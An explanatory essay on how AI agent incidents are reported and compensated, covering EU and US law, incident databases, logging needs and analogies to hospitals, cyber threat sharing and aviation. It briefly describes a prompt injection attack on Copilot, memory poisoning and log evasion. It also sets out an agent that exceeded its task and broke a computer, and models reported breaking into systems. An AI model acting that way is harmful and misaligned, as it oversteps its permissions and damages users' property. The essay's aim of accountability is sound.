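Article 73 of the EU AI Act almost certainly wouldn't require a provider to report a $400 loss caused by an AI agent. A shopping agent isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its provider has no duty to report under that article, whatever the loss. An agent that screens job applicants is on the list, but a $400 loss would hardly be serious harm to property.

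A bank's own AI system may be high-risk under the AI Act if it decides who gets a loan. Even then, a financial firm would file an extra report under the Act only if the incident involved fundamental rights, as discriminatory lending would, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Financial firms report major computer failures under a different EU law, but one customer's missing $400 wouldn't count as one.

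California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. At $400 each, more than 2.5 million people would have to lose money for the damage to exceed $1 billion. Even then, the incident might not qualify, because the definition covers only certain causes, such as theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and in this case a human fraudster took the money.

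The thresholds exclude much bigger failures too. The break-ins by Anthropic's models don't seem to meet California's definition, since they caused no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The public learned of them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

Regulators need some threshold for which mistakes must be reported. If agents made 100 million purchases a month and one in 10,000 went wrong, a duty to report each mistake would produce 10,000 reports a month, most of them about minor errors such as a wrong shoe size. A vendor could instead file a quarterly count of each type of mistake, with entries such as "Agent paid a private individual for branded goods that never arrived: 1,000 cases, $400,000." The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts quarterly summaries of some medical device malfunctions. A regulator would learn more from one such entry than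 from 50 scattered complaints, but only if customers told the vendor about their losses and the vendor kept count.

The EU's reporting threshold creates a different gap for security flaws. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a company doesn't have to report that an attacker could take over its agent, or even that one did, unless serious harm follows. By then, other vendors may have had the same weakness for months.

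### What Congress is considering

An American bill would collect reports of AI flaws before anyone gets hurt. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, run a voluntary reporting programme and set up a national database of the flaws. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the bill, H.R. 9333, on June 18, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026).

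The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that let an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not they have caused harm. An agent's tendency to pay private individuals for branded cameras could qualify. The vendor could then describe the tendency without having to say how many customers had lost money.

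NIST would do much less about incidents. It would bring together companies, researchers and other groups to consider whether a voluntary tracking process would be useful and worth the cost. It would have three years to report to Congress and recommend ways for companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies to share information. Individual users aren't on that list, and the bill doesn't provide for compensating them.

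The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, but the full House doesn't appear to have voted on it since. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A similar bill lapsed two years ago. The same committee approved that bill in September 2024, as Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) records no later action.

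A second bill, H.R. 9477, would require developers of advanced AI to report serious safety failures and security breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). It has one sponsor, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows no progress beyond its referral to a committee. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two other representatives proposed security standards for agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). Those standards might prevent some failures, but regulators wouldn't learn about the rest from the standards alone.

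### Collections built from the news

For now, most public information about AI incidents comes from voluntary projects. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit an incident. Editors review the submissions and group press stories about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage worldwide.

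The OECD defines an incident more broadly than the laws do. Its definition, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, includes harm to property and does not require the harm to be serious. A $400 loss might therefore qualify, but the OECD's monitor would find it only if a news outlet had covered it.

In 2025, the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. If countries used the same criteria, a regulator in France could compare its cases with those in Japan. The European Commission intends to align its own reporting with the framework, according to A&O Shearman. But the framework helps only when someone has the details to report, and press stories rarely give the cause of a failure.

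The explanations can be coarse. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, the AI Incident Database attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", a general label for skewed data. With the developer's records, an investigator might be able to tell whether the problem came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. The developer could then change those instructions, which it wouldn't know to do from the general label alone.

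Developers share some of this detail with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, also lets companies exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. These arrangements could spread an attack warning to other vendors quickly. They are less likely to spread reports of ordinary mistakes, such as an agent buying from the wrong shop. Small firms would again depend on their vendors to pass on both the warnings and the reports.

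### What an investigator needs to know

A useful report on an agent incident needs to help explain why the agent acted as it did, as well as describe the damage. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain Aim's email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from public information, but couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's request or had identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft would need to help the model distinguish hidden commands from user requests in the first case, and change what the model does after identifying a suspicious command in the second.

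Ezell and colleagues recommend including three kinds of information in a report:

- **Activity logs**, with private details removed.
- **System documentation**, including the exact version of the model and the software around it. An investigator can then check whether other failures involved the same version.
- **Tool information**, such as which websites and programs the agent could use and what it needed to log in.

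The company would keep more detailed records in case an investigator asked for them. For a shopping agent, these might include the contents of the cart before and after each action, any error messages, and recent software changes. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. That would help the many people who notice a loss only when their bank statement arrives.

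Pustozerova and colleagues drafted a longer list for security incidents. It adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant a false instruction there that the agent may not use until weeks later. It also includes who delegated the task to whom. If a user's assistant hires a second agent to find a camera, and the second agent asks a third to pay, the investigator needs to know which one accepted the fake shop as genuine.

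The list also distinguishes the freedom an agent officially had from the freedom it used. An agent might have to ask before every payment, but if its user clicks "approve" 40 times a day without looking, the approval step offers little protection. A report that mentioned only the official setting would not show this.

EU law will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but lawmakers have postponed this rule too. The rule doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool use, memory or delegation, and six months may be too short if an attacker works slowly.

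Long reports also carry risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to file a report, then use the report to learn the company's secrets. An attacker who knew which actions the log recorded could also take only actions it didn't record. The researchers hadn't observed either kind of attack, but both possibilities are good reasons to keep full logs away from the public and to store them where the agent can't edit them.

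### A report on one broken computer

In autumn 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an AI agent to connect to a computer on his home network. The agent connected, then continued acting after it had completed the task. Ezell and colleagues mention the case briefly, and Shlegeris published the log, which gives enough detail to fill in most of an incident report.

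| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Find a desktop computer on the home network and log in to it |
| Agent and model | A short program that Shlegeris wrote himself, which let Anthropic's Claude run commands on his laptop |
| Tools and access | The laptop's command line, a login for the desktop and permission to change its software |
| Freedom by design | It could run any command without asking |
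| Freedom in practice | Shlegeris looked away, came back to find it updating the desktop, and let it continue |
| Actions | It logged in, inspected the desktop, updated its software and edited the settings that control how it starts |
| Harm | The desktop no longer started |
| Likely causes | No approval step, more access than the task needed, and a model that went beyond its request |
| Needed for a full investigation | The model's exact version and settings, and the state of the desktop beforehand |
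| Repair or compensation | Neither scheme asks about this |

This record makes it fairly clear that an agent that only needs to log in shouldn't have permission to update the operating system, and should stop when it has done what the user asked. Someone who knew only that "an AI broke a computer" couldn't have worked that out.

Shlegeris could supply these details because he had built the agent, held the log and understood it. The camera buyer could report the request, the harm and perhaps the name of the shop, but the vendor would have to provide the rest. Shlegeris's case also shows that an incident can have no obvious company to report it. Anthropic made the model, but Shlegeris wrote the program that gave it unrestricted access to his laptop. None of the three laws would have required a report from either Anthropic or Shlegeris. A small firm that connects a model to its own accounts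 would be in much the same position, but would probably know less about what to look for in the log.

### Do the findings reach the person who lost money?

None of these schemes entitles the user to a copy of the findings. In the EU, a company that built both the agent and its underlying model normally reports a serious incident to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the country where the company or its representative is based. If such a company had its European base in Ireland and its agent harmed somebody in Spain, the AI Office would forward the report to the Irish authority.

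The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has companies state when the incident happened, when they detected it and when they realised that they had to report it. Those dates could help a user who suspects that the company knew about a problem and kept quiet. The Commission's *AI Act* (2025) lists the purposes of the reporting duty as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust, but not compensation.

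Users can complain to a national authority if they think a company has broken the AI Act, and the AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's offices, order the company to preserve records and impose fines. But it doesn't award damages, and it may use the information it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the Act, which seems to rule out giving a log to a user who wants to sue. The AI Office has four months to tell a national authority whether it will take up a case, but the amendments set no such deadline for answering a user.

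California also lets the public report incidents, but only the same extreme kinds that developers must report. H.R. 9333 is mainly a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their models, according to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. A customer might eventually find a flaw listed in the bill's database that matched their loss. That could help in a dispute with the vendor, but the customer would still have to prove that the flaw caused the loss.

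Victims of personal data leaks are slightly better off, because data protection laws often require the company to notify them directly. The notice may omit the cause, as most American ones now do, but they at least learn of the leak. The camera buyer has no right to be told that an agent had recorded the shop as suspicious.

Kesari's results on breach notices to state regulators suggest that users could still benefit from reports they never see. But for agent failures, the regulator would need to receive reports of small losses and have the power to make vendors fix the cause.

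Getting the money back would take another step. A vendor could give each affected customer a one-page summary of what the agent did, with a reference number that matched its report to the regulator. The camera buyer could then send the page to the bank, and the regulator could check whether the vendor had told the customer the same thing. The page would be easy to produce from the log, but it might end up with the customer's lawyer, so the vendor would have a reason to include as little as possible.

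## Can firms be made to pay and still be willing to share?

A vendor that writes an honest account of how its agent failed may be creating evidence for a customer's lawsuit. Sean McGregor thinks this risk is a large part of why companies share so little. He began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and pool them. McGregor (2026) acknowledges in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this hasn't happened.

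In the US, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents through a process called discovery. They also have to show that they suffered harm, and an incident record describes harm. The better the record explains the cause, the more useful it is to their lawyers, so the firms that understand AI failures best have the most reason not to write them down. McGregor points to March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

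He advises firms to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the firms' liability. For the fake camera shop, the requirement might be "Ask the user before paying anyone whose name differs from the shop's." Customers would get the fix, but the engineers' instructions wouldn't show that anybody had lost $400.

McGregor advises governments to start by collecting security incidents, because governments have long experience with software flaws and would meet less political resistance. Ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database, would have to wait.

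This is an argument from incentives, and nobody can count the records that firms decided not to keep. McGregor also notes that many firms collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

### Do lawsuits bring out the facts?

The opposing view is that firms keep failures to themselves anyway, and lawsuits force them to talk. Ross Anderson worked out what caused Britain's phantom withdrawals while preparing to testify for bank customers. The malpractice claims that helped anaesthetists reduce deaths existed only because patients sought compensation.

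In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to give customers' lawyers a security firm's report on how a hacker had stolen the bank's data. The bank had argued that the report was confidential because its own lawyers had commissioned it for the lawsuit. The ruling gave the customers' lawyers the best available explanation of the breach, but also gave other companies a reason to put less in writing.

Facts that come out this way often reach only the people in the case, because most lawsuits settle, courts can keep documents confidential, and arbitration is private. They also come out late. The American Association for Physician Leadership recounts a malpractice trial in which Richard Boothman defended the doctor. After losing, the patient told her doctor that she wouldn't have sued if she had known what she heard in the courtroom.

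### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Boothman went on to lead a programme at the University of Michigan's health system. Since 2001, it has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. In *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) used data from 1995 to 2007 to compare the system's record before and after the change.

New claims fell from a monthly average of 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. Legal costs fell by about 61%, after adjusting for the number of encounters.

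The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. Payments to patients also fell, by 59%. That could mean that doctors harmed fewer people, or that harmed people received less, which would benefit the hospital but not patients.

Michigan's health system also employs its doctors and owns its insurer, which makes it easier to agree on one offer. Doctors at Erlanger, a hospital group in Tennessee, buy their own insurance. After a similar programme began there, claims fell by 66% and defence costs by 51%, according to Insurance Journal's *Explaining Medical Errors Cut Liability Claims 66%* (2018), but this was another before-and-after study. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds* reports that 43% of the cases involving an error ended with an apology alone. Some of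 those patients may have wanted only an apology, but others may have given up money they could have won.

The best-designed test comes from Massachusetts. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar ones that didn't. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) allege three serious flaws in the Massachusetts study's statistics. LeCraw led the Tennessee study, so she has a stake too. Admitting errors probably doesn't raise a hospital's costs, but the evidence that it halves them is much weaker.

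Most disclosures don't lead to a payment. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 91% of 989 events didn't qualify for compensation and only 5% led to claims or lawsuits. The median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* compares this with about $225,000 for patients who won in court nationally. The gap doesn't prove that the hospitals underpaid, since people are more likely to go to court over severe injuries.

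It is less clear whether hospitals learned more. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* that investigations focused on safety uncover more risks than investigations that prepare for a lawsuit. That is plausible, though Boothman is defending his own approach. In Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, experts said that researchers still had to show a link between the programmes and safer care. Hospitals also apply the programmes inconsistently, and some worry that measuring how they respond to harm could create legal risk, according to *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*. McGregor's problem therefore arises even in organisations that had already decided to be open.

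A hospital can justify spending days investigating an injury that may cost it $75,000, but nobody will do that for a $400 camera. An agent vendor would therefore have to use software to read the activity log and draft the explanation.

### Does legal protection make firms share?

Companies in many industries exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that finds a malicious web address can send it to its industry's centre, which passes it on to other members, often without naming the bank. Agent vendors could share the addresses of fake shops in the same way.

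In 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims, but it must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Public records laws don't apply to what it shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Sharing also doesn't waive the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. But the Act doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over the failure itself, so customers can still sue a company that lost their data.

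The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a free system under the Act that sends warnings directly between computers. Only 2 of 188 participants shared anything with the department in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018, according to the DHS inspector general's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). Of 17 participants who gave feedback, 11 said the warnings lacked the context they needed to act.

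CISA's automated system for sharing cyber threat information had 304 participants at its peak in 2020 and 105 by 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The system still shared more than 10 million warnings and defensive measures in 2024, but one company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. In 2022, the total had collapsed after one federal agency stopped contributing.

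So legal protection wasn't enough. Contributing takes staff time, while a member that contributes nothing receives the same warnings. This is only one government system, though, and companies may share more in smaller groups where they know each other. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, deals with free riding by requiring its members to contribute.

Two lapses in the Act also provide some evidence of what happens without its protection. The Act was expired from September 30 until November 12, 2025, and lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) recounts. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing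 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). This is weak evidence about a permanent repeal, because the lapses were short and companies could hope that Congress would restore the protection retroactively.

The Act is due to expire again on December 11, 2026. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years as part of the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants limits on how the government deals with online speech in return for renewal.

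Even a long renewal would help with only some agent failures, because a prompt injection attack looks like a cyber threat but an agent that empties its user's inbox by mistake doesn't. The Act doesn't specifically mention AI, though Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed.

### How aviation protects people who report

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United shared the lesson only within the company. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

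The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme the next year and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. But pilots and others didn't trust a regulator that could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports.

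A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes the names, sends the identifying part of the form back to the pilot as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the problem looks dangerous, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

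The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot, but it can use radar records or a complaint from someone else. Even then, it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has had no violation in the previous five years (FAA, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, 2021). The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents without removing the names.

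By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. Nobody can calculate the risk of flying from these numbers. Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023 because more people flew, more of them knew about the system, and filing became easier. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. Nobody can tell from the figures how many accidents the system prevented, either, because there is no similar country without such a system to compare.

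People who want blameless reporting for AI, including McGregor, often cite aviation. But NASA's system mostly handles close calls, in which there is nobody to compensate. It also protects individuals from a regulator, while an AI vendor mainly worries about being sued by its customers.

Aviation has other rules for accidents. Airliners must carry flight recorders, so the basic facts don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Federal law keeps the official accident investigators' conclusions out of damages trials, but lawyers can use the facts the investigators collected. On most international flights, a treaty makes airlines pay proven damages for a death or injury, up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, however careful they were. Airlines both pay and share because separate rules cover each.

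### What would each design cost the victims?

Suppose the 1,000 people who each lost $400 to fake camera shops all used the same vendor's agent. If the vendor keeps quiet about the cause, perhaps 5% of them claim successfully and it pays $20,000. If it publishes the cause, perhaps half do and it pays $200,000, so being open costs it $180,000.

Suppose that banks repay all 1,000 victims and bill the vendor. The vendor owes $400,000 whether or not it explains what happened, so it saves nothing by keeping quiet. Liability discourages sharing most when victims need the vendor's explanation to get paid. Making the vendor pay more victims automatically could make it more willing to share.

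The main designs would ask different things of the people harmed.

| Design | What the vendor gets | What it costs victims |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the report but not the underlying facts | It can analyse a failure frankly without creating evidence | They must explain the failure themselves, perhaps with a paid expert |
| Pay victims without a finding of fault | A predictable bill and fewer lawsuits | Payments may have a ceiling, and victims may have to give up the right to sue |
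| Limit liability for vendors that report | A cap on damages | Anyone who loses more than the cap bears the rest |
| Keep logs and release them to the harmed user | Clearer rules about what to store | Little money, but more stored private data that could leak |

American apology laws give some idea of what the first design might cost claimants. In 36 states, patients can't use a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a study by Ho and Liu, which found that payments to patients were 13%, or $32,342, lower in states with such a law. Some patients may have settled for less because they appreciated the apology, but others may have lost useful evidence. Payments should fall less if the law protects only the vendor's analysis and leaves the activity log available as evidence.

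No-fault compensation suits small losses best, because the victims give up little by losing the right to sue. But the vendor could dispute whether a loss was covered, so it would still have some reason to withhold the log.

A cap on damages in return for reporting is the most dangerous of the four for early adopters. If an agent destroys a small firm's records at a cost of $30,000 and the cap is $5,000, the firm is left with a $25,000 loss, and the vendor's report mostly helps other people. The FAA's waiver is a better model because it removes a public penalty without limiting victims' claims. A law for agents could waive fines for vendors that report promptly but still make them pay for the full loss.

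The right to a log would help the user directly. Vendors couldn't easily avoid it by writing less, because software produces the log automatically, though the law would have to specify what the log must contain. Many users couldn't interpret a log without help. It also covers only one person's case, so the camera buyer still wouldn't learn that 999 other people had lost money in the same way.

Trout and colleagues, including McGregor, recommend combining mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents with a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's. Anonymity should bring in more reports, but it would make it harder for victims to connect a report to their own loss, so they would need the log as well.

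A workable combination would start with the bank refunding the camera buyer within days and billing the vendor. The buyer would also get the log. The vendor's engineers could then report to a shared database that the agent had detected the odd payee and paid anyway, and no lawyer could use their report in court. The small firm that lost $30,000 could still sue using its own log, but it would probably have to hire an expert to work out what the vendor's engineers had already written down.
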